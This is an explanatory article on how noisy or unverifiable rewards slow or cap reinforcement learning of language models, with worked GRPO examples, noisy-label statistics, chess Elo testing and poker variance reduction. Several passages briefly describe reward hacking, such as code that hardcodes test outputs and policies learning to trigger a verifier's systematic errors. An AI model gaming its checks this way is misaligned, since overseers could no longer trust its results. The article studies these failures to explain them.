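# How noisy or unverifiable rewards limit reinforcement learning and self-play

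## Rewards, verifiers and the ways a signal can fail

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system attempts a task, receives a numerical score, and changes so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The method first became famous through programs that play games. Since late 2024, AI companies have also relied on it to make large language models, the systems behind chatbots, better at mathematics and programming. The system can learn without being shown good solutions, but it needs a score, which may be random, wrong, late or missing. Researchers can use statistics to work out part of how much each of these faults limits learning, but only experiments can settle the rest.

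### Policies, rollouts and verifiers

The system being trained is the policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates the idea with a thermostat. The thermostat reads the room temperature, turns the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random. Over many episodes, it makes the choices that led to reward more often, until it turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

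For a language model, the situation is usually a prompt and the action is the whole written answer. One complete attempt is called a rollout. The policy starts as a model that has already learned a lot from text. A single reward normally covers the entire answer, however many reasoning steps it contains.

A policy-gradient update turns that reward into a change in the policy's parameters, the adjustable numbers that fix its behaviour. It multiplies two things:

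change in parameters ∝ (how good the attempt was) × (the direction that makes the attempt more likely)

Each update follows the gradient of the logarithm of the attempt's probability, multiplied by a factor that is usually the reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward of comparable attempts. This difference is called the advantage. A positive factor makes the attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Because probabilities sum to one, making one answer more likely reduces the total probability of the others. Lambert shows that subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the expected update unchanged and makes individual updates less erratic. The formula does not take into account why an attempt scored well, so a mistaken reward affects the update exactly as a correct one does.

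The verifier is whatever turns an attempt into a reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, distinguishes programs that compare a final answer with an answer key, programs that run the attempt (unit tests for code, a proof checker for formal mathematics), and language models that judge an answer against a reference. *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open language models, introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training in which an automatic check replaces the usual reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer.

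Lambert gives two examples of such checks. In the first, the policy is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, writes out its working and puts the result in a marked box. A short program extracts the number, compares it with 77 and gives a reward of 1 or 0. In the second, the policy writes a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, and the verifier runs it on the inputs 0, 1 and 10. A program that merely stored the three correct outputs would also pass, which would be a false positive, a wrong attempt that the verifier accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe a false negative, a right answer that the verifier rejects. In their example, the answer key has 1/2, the policy writes 0.5, and the checker rejects it because it compares the two as strings.

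Suppose a verifier accepts 90 percent of right attempts and 20 percent of wrong ones. Its false negative rate is then 10 percent and its false positive rate 20 percent. A right attempt receives an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.2, and the policy can learn which is better only from the gap of 0.7. Statisticians call this gap Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong attempts equally often, and negative for one that rewards wrong attempts more often than right ones.

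All of this depends on what counts as a right attempt, which the designer has already chosen. If the aim is sound reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive, as Gupta and Joshi point out, and a checker that examines only the final answer will never detect it. A proxy reward is a measurable score that stands in for the quality actually wanted. Raising the proxy without improving that quality is reward hacking.

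Games avoid much of this trouble because the rules settle who won. They also allow self-play, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, describe as an agent interacting with copies or past versions of itself. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 played 80 percent of its training games against its latest version and 20 percent against older ones, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The older opponents were meant to stop the system from forgetting how to beat styles of play that its latest version no longer used. People also use the term self-play for a system that sets itself problems and then attempts them, which requires a verifier other than the rules of a game.

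### One update by hand

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now a common algorithm for RLVR. The policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in that paper), and the verifier scores each one. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If a verifier that makes no mistakes grades eight answers, two of them right, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25. Their squared distances from the mean average 0.1875, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives about +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. The average here divides by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Software that divides by one less would give +1.62 and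 −0.54. GRPO applies the +1.73 to every token, or word fragment, of a right answer, including any false starts. It also limits how much an update can gain by moving a token's probability far from its old value.

If the verifier also accepts one wrong answer, there are three 1s and five 0s, so the mean rises to 0.375 and the standard deviation to 0.484. Accepted answers then get an advantage of about +1.29 and rejected ones about −0.77. The wrongly accepted answer goes from −0.58 to +1.29, so the update reinforces it as strongly as the two correct answers, whose own advantage falls by about a quarter.

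If the verifier instead rejects one of the two right answers, the other right answer gets +2.65 and the remaining seven answers, including the rejected right one, get −0.38. The largest advantage possible in a group of eight is +2.65, and any answer that is the only one to pass gets it, even if it is wrong. A single false positive on a problem where all eight answers are wrong would therefore carry more weight than a right answer does on an easier problem. Lambert notes that dividing by the standard deviation favours prompts on which nearly all answers pass or nearly all fail, and that a variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division but gives less weight to rare successes that may be worth learning from.

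When all eight answers pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Gupta and Joshi observe that such groups are common even when the verifier is correct.

### Five defects

When error in a reward is resampled, each scoring of the same answer carries a fresh error, and the average settles as scores accumulate. A cheap kitchen scale works the same way when it shows slightly different weights for the same bag of flour. With a pass-or-fail verifier, the average may not settle on the true value of 1 or 0, but right answers will still score higher on average than wrong ones as long as J is above zero.

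A misprint in an exam's answer key is a persistent error. Everyone who answers question 7 correctly loses the mark, even if the papers are marked again. Learners can profit from some persistent errors but not others. A grader who favours long essays teaches students to write long essays, whereas learning about the misprint doesn't help anyone on the other questions. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between random and systematic verifier errors. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on something else about the question or answer, such as a keyword. A random verifier's false positive and false negative rates stay constant during training, but a systematic verifier's rates can shift as the policy learns to trigger or avoid the errors. Gupta and Joshi call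 a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

Outcome luck can make a reward misleading even when it is measured correctly. Someone who spends the rent on lottery tickets and wins has made a bad decision, though their bank balance afterwards is accurate. Checking the balance again would not reveal this; only the results of many more such decisions would show what the habit is worth. Luck therefore acts like a persistent error when one re-examines a single attempt, and like a resampled error across many attempts.

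Wei, whose conjecture about verification comes up below, gives an example of delayed feedback. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. That leaves time for few trials, and by the time the result arrives, the dieters have made thousands of other choices that could explain it. Some algorithms make delay a bigger problem by discounting later rewards. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its original value. Language model training usually applies no discount because it treats the whole answer as one action.

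Finally, there may be no agreed check. Two wedding guests can hear the same speech correctly and still disagree about whether it was good. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states formally that no deterministic verifier can be perfectly accurate where people disagree irreducibly about what is right. A verifier that gives one verdict on the speech must contradict one of the guests. Taking a vote produces a usable number, but that number measures popularity with a particular set of voters, and the designer has to decide whether that is the goal.

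In real tasks, the reward signal often has several defects at once. It takes a year or more to see whether a hiring decision was good, the result depends on events nobody could have foreseen, and even then two managers may disagree about it.

### Slower learning and a lower ceiling

A defective reward can slow learning, so that the policy needs more attempts to reach the same level, or it can lower the level at which learning stops. Egashira and colleagues distinguish these effects by tracking the oracle reward, the score a perfect verifier would have given. In delayed training, the oracle reward runs below that of a run with accurate rewards but ends at about the same value. In a plateau, it rises and then levels off at a lower value than in that run. In a collapse, it eventually falls because the rewarded behaviour interferes with the real task.

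GRPO can plateau when its verifier is too lenient. Suppose a verifier for sums accepts any answer within one percent of the true value. The policy improves until all its answers fall inside that margin. Every answer in a group then passes, so every advantage is zero. Training stops, and more computing power would not help, although most of the answers may still be wrong.

When reward errors still leave right answers scoring higher on average, the policy improves, though unsteadily, and more attempts can make up for the noise. For this reason, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that noisy rewards with J above zero mostly slow training. But when an error favours a kind of wrong answer that the policy can learn to produce, extra attempts only make the policy better at producing it.

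Slower learning and a lower ceiling can be hard to tell apart in practice. A run that needs twice as many steps looks like one with a lower ceiling if the budget runs out halfway. The verifier's score doesn't help either, because it may be close to its maximum during a plateau. Distinguishing them requires a better check than the one used in training, at least on a sample.

### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. He calls this verifier's law. It builds on the difference in effort between doing a task and checking it. A sudoku is much quicker to check than to solve. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking the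 facts in an essay can take longer than writing it.

Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable in this sense:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes a few seconds;
- many checks can run at the same time;
- the result of the check tracks the quality of the solution closely;
- the reward is a matter of degree, so that it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem.

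People can improve some of these by preparing in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a thorough set of tests does much the same for a program, so a task's verifiability can change. Andrej Karpathy made a similar claim in November 2025 (reproduced in Willison, 2025). His conditions are that one can start a new attempt, make many attempts, and reward each one automatically. The first is missing from Wei's list and would rule out many everyday tasks, such as negotiations, which nobody can rerun.

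Wei argues for the law on the grounds that a network learns most when it can take many update steps with a lot of signal in each. Wei also notes that most benchmarks researchers have proposed are easy to check, and that AI has solved them. The mechanism is plausible, but the benchmark record is weaker evidence than it seems. As Wei also remarks, a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-check tasks on which people have tried equally hard and that could serve as a comparison.

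The law is best treated as a conjecture, and it could fail in two ways. Systems might improve at tasks that are hard to check by learning in some other way, or they might stall on tasks that are easy to check. A proof checker is close to a perfect judge of formal proofs, but if none of the policy's rollouts contains a valid proof, they all fail and GRPO has no signal to learn from. Wei's restriction to solvable tasks does not help much, since it is hard to know in advance which tasks are solvable.

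The fourth property also needs more care than Wei gives it. Two verifiers could each misjudge 5 percent of a policy's answers before training starts, one at random and the other because it accepts every answer that contains a certain phrase. Their verdicts might track quality equally closely at that point, but only the second verifier gives the policy something unrelated to the task to learn.

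## How random error multiplies the trials needed

A verifier whose mistakes are random costs extra attempts, and elementary statistics gives the size of the bill.

### The basic law

Suppose the average rewards of two policies differ by D, and single rewards scatter around their average with standard deviation s. After n attempts, a policy's measured average is typically off by about s/√n. The difference between two such averages is off by about √2 times as much, because both contribute error. For the true gap to be twice that size, each policy needs

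n = 8s²/D² attempts

The factor of 8 comes from requiring the difference between the policies to be two standard errors, in which case the better policy scores higher about 98% of the time. A stricter standard would raise the 8 but leave s²/D² unchanged.

A pass-or-fail reward with success rate p has variance p(1 − p). For success rates of 50 and 55 percent, the variance s² is just under 0.25 and the squared difference D² is 0.0025, so each policy needs about 800 attempts.

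Now let the verifier flip each verdict with probability e. An attempt passes if it is right and the verdict stands, or if it is wrong and the verdict flips, so the measured success rate is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

Every gap between policies shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e. If the verifier flips 20 percent of verdicts, 50 percent stays at 50 but 55 falls to 53, and the comparison takes about 2,200 attempts each. At 40 percent flips the gap is a single point and the number is about 20,000. The scatter barely changes, since a pass-or-fail score near 50 percent is already as variable as it can be. The number of trials therefore rises by 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 1.6 at 10 percent flips, 2.8 at 20, 25 at 40 and 100 at 45. (When the false positive and false negative rates differ, J takes the place of 1 − 2e.)

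| Success rates compared | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | 800 | 2,200 | 20,000 |
| 50% and 52.5% | 3,200 | 8,900 | 80,000 |
| 50% and 51% | 20,000 | 56,000 | 500,000 |
| 90% and 91% | 6,900 | 42,000 | 490,000 |

Halving D quadruples the number of attempts needed, so noise does the most harm late in training, when the remaining gains are small. Detecting a change that lifts a weak policy from 10 to 40 percent takes about 15 attempts with each version of the policy, or 54 if the verifier flips a fifth of its verdicts. Later, a policy may have only one-point gains left, and flipping 20 percent of verdicts adds tens of thousands of attempts to the number needed to detect each one. The increase in the last row of the table is larger than the general factor predicts. With perfect verdicts, a policy that nearly always succeeds gets steady rewards, which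 makes small gains easier to detect, but flipped verdicts make those rewards vary more.

Each training update follows a direction estimated from a batch of rollouts, not from a comparison of two finished policies, and the errors of many small updates partly cancel. The figures above therefore indicate how the number of trials needed scales, but they poorly predict the length of any particular run.

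### Learning from noisy labels

The same factor appeared decades ago in the theory of noisy labels, which studies learning from examples whose given answers are sometimes wrong. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagine a customs official who must learn to recognise smugglers on sight. During training, the official searches every traveller, but each search gives the wrong verdict with probability e, regardless of who the traveller is. The official then picks, from a finite list of candidate rules, the one that contradicts the fewest verdicts.

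The true rule contradicts a fraction e of the verdicts. A rule that is wrong about a fraction d of travellers contradicts e + d(1 − 2e) of them. As long as e is below one half, the true rule's rate of contradictions is lower by d(1 − 2e), and enough examples will reveal the difference. The number of examples needed again grows as 1/(1 − 2e)², but only logarithmically with the number of rules. With that many examples, the rule with the fewest contradictions is, with high probability, nearly right. The official doesn't need to know e, because the best rule's rate of contradictions provides an estimate of it. However, Angluin and Laird prove that finding the rule with the fewest contradictions can be computationally intractable even for very simple kinds of rules.

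More examples can make up for frequent errors largely because the errors are random. Angluin and Laird cite Kearns and Li's result that, for a very wide class of rules, no learner can succeed once the rate of errors chosen by an adversary reaches the error rate the learner is aiming for. Given enough examples, a learner aiming for 95 percent accuracy can cope with 40 percent random flips, but not with 5 percent malicious ones.

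Practical learners rarely count contradictions. They minimise a smoother loss function, and noise can distort it. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) cites a proof by Long and Servedio that, for some common losses, even symmetric flips can leave a learner close to guessing. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, offer a repair. They assume that the learner knows the error rates, which may differ between the two classes but not between examples within a class. They then replace the loss with one whose average over the noise equals the true loss. For a pass-or-fail reward with symmetric flips, the same idea gives

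corrected reward = (observed reward − e)/(1 − 2e)

If 20 percent of results are flipped, the correction changes a pass to 1.33 and a fail to −0.33. A right answer passes 80 percent of the time, so it averages 1, while a wrong one averages 0. With enough examples, the learner approaches the best true performance that its class of rules allows. However, at a flip rate of e, the margin of error can be up to 1/(1 − 2e) times as wide. Since that margin shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, offsetting the noise can take up to 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) presents a method that works without knowing the error rates, provided that they sum to less than 1 and do not vary with the example.

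### What a corrected reward restores

Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, applied this correction to reinforcement learning. They proved that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, still converges to the best policy, and that it needs at most on the order of 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many samples when flips are symmetric. The correction restores the full gap between right and wrong answers, but it increases the scatter by the same factor, so it does not reduce the number of samples needed, and telling 50 from 55 percent still takes 2,200 attempts each.

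Wang and colleagues estimate the error rates by observing the reward for the same action many times and treating the most common value as the true reward. This works only if the true reward for that action is fixed. If outcomes vary by chance, repeated observations cannot distinguish an error in the reward from a real difference in outcome.

The plain correction has no effect in GRPO because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any rescaling of the rewards, as El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) point out in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. They therefore divide by an estimate of the noise-free standard deviation instead. Dr. GRPO skips the division, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/(1 − 2e). Egashira and colleagues describe a similar method as effectively a change in the learning rate.

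A larger advantage can still matter because many training runs include a KL penalty, which discourages the policy's probabilities from moving away from those of the starting model. Noise weakens the effect of the reward but not of the penalty, so the two balance at a lower success rate. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that this endpoint is strictly worse than the one reached with clean rewards, however long training lasts.

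The size of the loss depends on the penalty. Without the division, the final odds of a right answer are the starting odds times exp((1 − 2e)/β), where β is the penalty's weight. If a model starts at 20 percent and would reach 90 percent with perfect verdicts, flipping 20 percent of verdicts lowers its endpoint to about 68 percent. With a penalty one-tenth as heavy, both endpoints are above 99.9 percent, so the theorem hardly matters.

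In their experiments, a small Qwen model trained with Dr. GRPO scored 74.3 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with clean rewards. With 20 percent false positives and 30 percent false negatives, it scored 65.9 percent, and the correction raised that to 70.6. At 40 and 50 percent, the correction recovered less than a third of the loss. A Llama model did better with light noise and the correction than with no noise, which suggests that the correction also affects training in ways unrelated to noise.

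Estimating the error rates requires trusted examples, and the number needed also grows as one over the square of J. With about 750 right and 750 wrong answers, El Mansouri and colleagues could guarantee their estimates of J only to within roughly 20 percent for the two reward models they used.

### Errors that depend on the example

All of these guarantees fail if some examples attract more errors than others. Angluin and Laird give a small example, adapted here to the customs hall. Suppose all travellers are smugglers, but of two types. Type A makes up a tenth of the traffic, and searches give the wrong verdict on 60 percent of them. Type B makes up the rest, with an error rate of 48 percent. The true rule, that everyone smuggles, contradicts 49.2 percent of the verdicts, while the false rule that only type B smuggles contradicts 47.2 percent. Although the average error rate is below one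 half, a learner that picks the rule with the fewest contradictions will tend to choose the false one, and more data makes that choice more likely.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, turn this into a general bound. They measure how much of the true signal survives in the labels at each point, on a scale where symmetric flips leave 1 − 2e. Call this κ, and let a fraction f of cases fall below a chosen level of κ. For problems with two classes, no learner can guarantee an excess error smaller than about

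f/2 + constant/(κ√n)

The second term shrinks as data accumulate, and keeping it constant takes 1/κ² times as many examples. The first term does not contain n, so more data does not reduce it. If an answer key is more often wrong than right on a tenth of questions, a learner with no other information must incur up to five percentage points of extra error in the worst case, and one that follows the key may incur all ten. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) also derives an error floor proportional to the noise level.

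Zhu and colleagues also show that fitting the noisy labels as if they were correct is nearly optimal in this worst case. This is consistent with the work on corrected losses, which assumes that the error rates are known and the same for every example in a class. The correction can fail when that assumption doesn't hold. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which the wrong labels were the model's own typical mistakes, and a correction did not help even when it used the true error rates.

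### Grading again, larger batches and baselines

Repeated grading removes only the verifier's share of the scatter. In the comparison of 50 with 55 percent at 20 percent flips, averaging k independent gradings of each attempt cuts the number of attempts per policy to about

800 + 1,400/k

Grading each attempt three times reduces the number of attempts needed from 2,200 to about 1,300, but raises the total number of gradings from 2,200 to 3,800. No number of gradings reduces the attempts needed below 800, because the policies' successes and failures also vary. Regrading is worthwhile when an attempt takes much more time or compute than a grading, as with a long software task. Otherwise it is better to grade each attempt once and make new attempts.

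The formula also requires fresh errors each time. If gradings share some of their mistakes, with an average correlation of φ between their errors, then k of them are worth only

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/φ. A program that returns the same verdict on the same answer every time has φ = 1, so running it again gains nothing.

Asking different models helps less than asking independent judges would, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same sort could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51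 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected.

Judgments from newer, more accurate models are also correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.56 among three frontier models from different companies, each more than 90 percent accurate. Together, the three provide about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. In their test of ten weaker judges voting on 100 pairs of answers, counting every vote as a separate trial produced a significant difference in 79 percent of samples, compared with 52 percent when each pair counted once.

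Larger batches average over new attempts, so they reduce the noise from both the verifier's random errors and the policy's own variation. Doubling the batch halves the variance of each update but uses twice as many attempts, so the total number needed stays roughly the same. Larger batches still help in practice because attempts can run in parallel and a steadier update allows a larger step. A smaller learning rate achieves much the same averaging over several updates, but neither method reduces an error that recurs in every batch.

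A baseline lowers s without any new attempts. Suppose a policy passes 90 percent of the time on easy prompts and 10 percent on hard ones, in equal numbers. The variance of the rewards is 0.25 overall but only 0.09 among answers to the same prompt. Subtracting each prompt's average reward as the baseline removes the variance caused by difficulty and cuts the attempts needed by almost two thirds. If the verifier flips 20 percent of verdicts, the variance within a prompt is 0.19 and the reduction falls to about a quarter. Gupta and Joshi note that the baseline also cancels any undeserved reward given equally to every answer to a prompt. It does not remove errors that favour one answer over another.

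## What game ratings show about luck and skill

In chess or poker, the rules determine who won, so the reward has no verifier error. The reward can still be misleading because the better player sometimes loses. Rating systems estimate skill from long records of wins and losses, which can also be used to calculate how many extra trials luck makes necessary.

### The Elo system

Arpad Elo devised the rating system that most chess organisations use. Only the gap between two ratings has a meaning. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then A's expected score is

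E = 1/(1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Equal players expect 0.5, and a player who is 100 points ahead expects 0.64. After each game, both ratings move:

new rating = old rating + k × (actual score − expected score)

With k = 20, a favourite who is 100 points ahead gains 7.2 points for a win and drops 12.8 for a loss. If the gap is accurate, the favourite wins 64 percent of the time and these changes average out to zero. If the true gap is larger, the favourite wins more often and the rating gap grows. A large k lets the rating keep up with a player who improves quickly, but it also makes the rating jump after every lucky result.

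Real results can differ from the formula's predictions. According to *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), from the international chess federation FIDE, results from 53,305 tournaments between 2010 and 2014 did not follow the official table of expected scores. In March 2024, FIDE moved players' ratings closer together to make the table and results agree, although nobody's play had changed.

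Near equality, each Elo point adds about 0.144 percentage points to the expected score, so a player who is 5 points better expects about 50.7 percent. Without draws, a single result has a standard deviation of 0.5. For the margin of 0.0072 to be two standard errors,

n = (1/0.0072)² ≈ 19,000 games

This is half of what the formula 8s²/D² would give, because a head-to-head match compares one average with a fixed 50 percent rather than comparing two averages that both contain error. If half the games are draws, the variance halves and so does the number of games needed. A gain of one point would take 25 times as many games to detect as a gain of five.

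### Measuring tiny gains in practice

The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program that regularly wins engine championships, face this problem with almost every change they propose. They test changes on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers. Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* describes how Fishtest uses fewer games to test a change.

Fishtest treats each pair of games as one unit. Both games start from the same opening, and the two versions of the program swap colours between them. Strong programs draw too often from balanced positions, so testers choose openings that favour one side. Which version gets the better side is luck, and having each version play both sides largely cancels that luck.

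A test of a neural network that Stockfish adopted in November 2025, recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251130-2058* (2025), shows how pairing games reduces the number needed. The new version won 34,028 games, lost 33,570 and drew 63,122, a gain of 1.2 Elo points. If the 130,720 games were independent, this result would be 1.8 standard errors above equality. It is 2.5 above when the games are counted in pairs, because the pairs vary less than independent games would, and this improvement is about what doubling the number of games would have given.

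Fishtest also expresses gains in normalized Elo, which divides the winning margin by the spread of the results. The expected length of a test then depends on the gain the developers want to detect, not on the draw rate or the choice of openings. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026) records a test in which a loss of 1.50 ordinary Elo points corresponded to a loss of 2.95 normalized points.

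Finally, Fishtest decides how many games to play as the results come in. It uses a sequential test to compare two hypotheses, for instance that a change adds 0 points and that it adds 2. It keeps updating the logarithm of the ratio between the results' likelihoods under the two hypotheses, estimating unknown quantities such as the draw rate from the same data. It stops when the logarithm reaches 2.94 or -2.94, where the results are about 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. With these limits, the test has about a 5 percent chance of accepting the wrong hypothesis, whichever one is true.

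A sequential test with bounds of 0 and 2 normalized points takes about 160,000 games on average if the true gain equals one of the bounds, and about 260,000 if it lies halfway between them. A fixed-length test with the same error rates would take about 330,000. The sequential test saves the most games on harmful changes. A change that lowers strength by 4 points fails after about 36,000 games on average.

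The Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists Stockfish's bounds as 0 and 2 for short games and 0.5 and 2.5 for long ones. For simplifications, which only need to avoid weakening the program, the bounds are −1.75 and 0.25. Developers of weaker programs use bounds as wide as 0 and 10, which cuts the expected number of games by a factor of 25. They can do this because large improvements to a weak program are still possible.

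A change that made Stockfish spend 5 percent less time on its first move shows how many games a test usually takes. It passed after 78,496 short games, with 10 seconds a side plus a tenth of a second per move, and 94,872 long games with six times as much time, according to Next Chess Move's *Use 5% less time on first move*. Testing the neural network took 130,720 short games and 51,144 long ones. Such gains add up. According to Stockfish, version 19 is up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18.

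A measured gain also depends on the test conditions. The changes that caused the 1.50-point loss had passed two tests in much longer games, one of 78,172 games and the other of 44,360, and they reduced the program's strength only when it had little time to choose its moves.

### Chess with coin flips

Fishtest has to detect a small difference in skill in a game with no dice or cards. Dice and cards add luck, and *Measuring Skill and Chance in Games* (Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler, 2017) proposes a way to measure how much. Its purpose was to give a standard to courts, which in many countries must decide whether a game depends mainly on chance.

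Researchers gave every player of a game a starting rating of 0, ran the Elo update through all the recorded matches, and chose the k that made the predicted scores best fit the actual ones. They used the standard deviation of the final ratings to measure skill. In a game of pure chance, past results don't help predict future ones, so with enough data the ratings should stay close together.

This left open how wide the spread of ratings must be for a game to count as mostly skill. To set a benchmark, they replaced a random half of the results in their chess data with chance outcomes, in which either player was equally likely to win and draws were as common as in real games. They then recalculated everyone's ratings and called the result 50%-chess. Any game with a narrower spread than 50%-chess counts as mainly chance.

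The final version of the study, published in 2020, used more than four million online games of chess, poker and the German card game skat. Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker* (2020) gives the standard deviation of player ratings as over 170 points for chess, 45 for 50%-chess and no more than 30 for poker and skat. Go had a larger standard deviation than chess. By the Elo formula, a player one standard deviation better than an opponent expects to score at least 73 percent in chess, 56 percent in 50%-chess and at most 54 percent in poker. In poker, the better player needs about a hundred games to have a 75 percent chance of winning more of them than the opponent.

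The 2017 working paper used different data, from 4.25 million chess games, 194,032 poker tournaments and 42,155 backgammon matches. Each poker tournament was between two players and ended when one held all the chips, so a single result covers many hands. Duersch and colleagues calculated the spreads for all players and again for regulars, who had played at least 100 matches.

| Game (2017 figures) | Spread, all players | Score of a player one spread better | Spread, regulars | Score of a regular one spread better |
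|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 123 | 67.0% | 188 | 74.7% |
| 50%-chess | 28 | 54.0% | 56 | 58.0% |
| Backgammon | 12 | 51.8% | 36 | 55.2% |
| Poker | 6 | 50.9% | 31 | 54.4% |

Counting only regulars makes the spread of poker ratings five times as wide, largely because players with only a few matches are still close to the starting rating. The number of matches a better player needs for a 75 percent chance of leading falls from 1,405 to 59. The four games rank in the same order in both groups, but the size of the gaps between them depends heavily on which players are counted.

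Duersch and colleagues also found that coin flips would have to decide roughly three in every four chess games to produce a spread like poker's. If skill decides only a quarter of the games, a player's expected margin over 50 percent shrinks to a quarter of its size, so the number of games needed to confirm it rises 16-fold. Confirming a 5-point advantage in chess would take about 309,000 games instead of 19,000. A coin flip picks the wrong winner half the time, so deciding three in four games this way has the same effect as a verifier that reverses 37.5 percent of verdicts.

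In the published figures, replacing half the chess games cut the spread of ratings to about a quarter, not a half, so the comparison with diluted chess does not show that luck decides three poker games in four. The drop is larger partly because noisier results compress large Elo gaps more than small ones. The way k is fitted probably contributes too. In the 2017 data, the best k fell from 57 for chess to 11.7 for 50%-chess, and a lower k keeps players closer to their starting ratings.

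Skill still matters in poker. In every game in the 2017 paper, including poker, a player's past average helped predict the next result, which could not happen in a game of pure chance. Professionals can make a living from a small advantage by playing many games and seeking out weak opponents. The average rating gap between two opponents in the data was five times the standard deviation of all ratings in poker, but less than one standard deviation in chess.

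### Poker matches that were too short

A program cannot play hundreds of thousands of games against professionals. In 2015, the poker program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that it lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, which professionals consider a huge margin. (The big blind is a compulsory bet used as the unit of account.) Even so, the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

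In Burch and colleagues' simulations of the same kind of poker, the result of one hand had a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds. If hands in the Claudico match varied as much, the standard error after 80,000 hands was about 4.6 big blinds per 100 hands, half the size of the loss. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that strong professionals typically win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands. Establishing an advantage of that size at two standard errors would take about 270,000 hands.

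Libratus, a later program, played 120,000 hands against four professionals. Kim and Sandholm (2026) note in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* that the match took 20 days, with play from morning to evening, and had a $200,000 prize pool. Under the same assumption about scatter, two standard errors would be about 7.5 big blinds per 100 hands. That is precise enough to confirm a margin as large as Claudico's loss, but not a professional's usual advantage.

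### Taking the luck out of the score

AIVAT, the method that Burch and colleagues introduced, gets more information from each hand. It starts from the chips won or lost and corrects for events whose probabilities are known, such as the deal of a card. It needs a value function, a formula or program that estimates how many chips a position is worth. For each card, AIVAT adds

(average estimated value over all the cards that could have come) − (estimated value after the card that came)

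The correction is negative after a lucky card and positive after an unlucky one.

Suppose a player has a one in three chance of getting a helpful last card. The value function values the position at +12 big blinds with that card and −3 without it, an average of +2. The correction is −10 after the helpful card and +5 otherwise. If the player actually wins 15 in the first case and loses 4 in the second, the adjusted scores are +5 and +1. The raw scores are 19 apart and the adjusted scores only 4 apart, but both pairs average +2.33 when weighted by the chance of each case.

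The average is still right even though the value function in this example is slightly wrong. AIVAT weights the possible cards by their true probabilities, so the corrections average to zero for any value function chosen in advance. A poor value function removes less luck but does not favour either player.

Good poker players also act at random some of the time, sometimes betting with a given hand and sometimes checking. If researchers know a program's strategy, they know the probability of each action, and AIVAT can correct for the program's choices in the same way. AIVAT also averages the result over all the private cards the program could have held, weighting each possible hand by how likely the program was to play it that way. This works because the opponent cannot see those cards and would have acted the same whatever cards the program held.

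Burch and colleagues tested the method on a million simulated hands of no-limit Texas hold'em. Correcting for the cards alone reduced the standard deviation from 26.0 chips to 21.3. Averaging over private cards as well reduced it to 16.1, and the full method reduced it to 8.1. That is less than a third of the original value, so confirming a professional's advantage takes about a tenth as many hands, or about 26,000 instead of 270,000.

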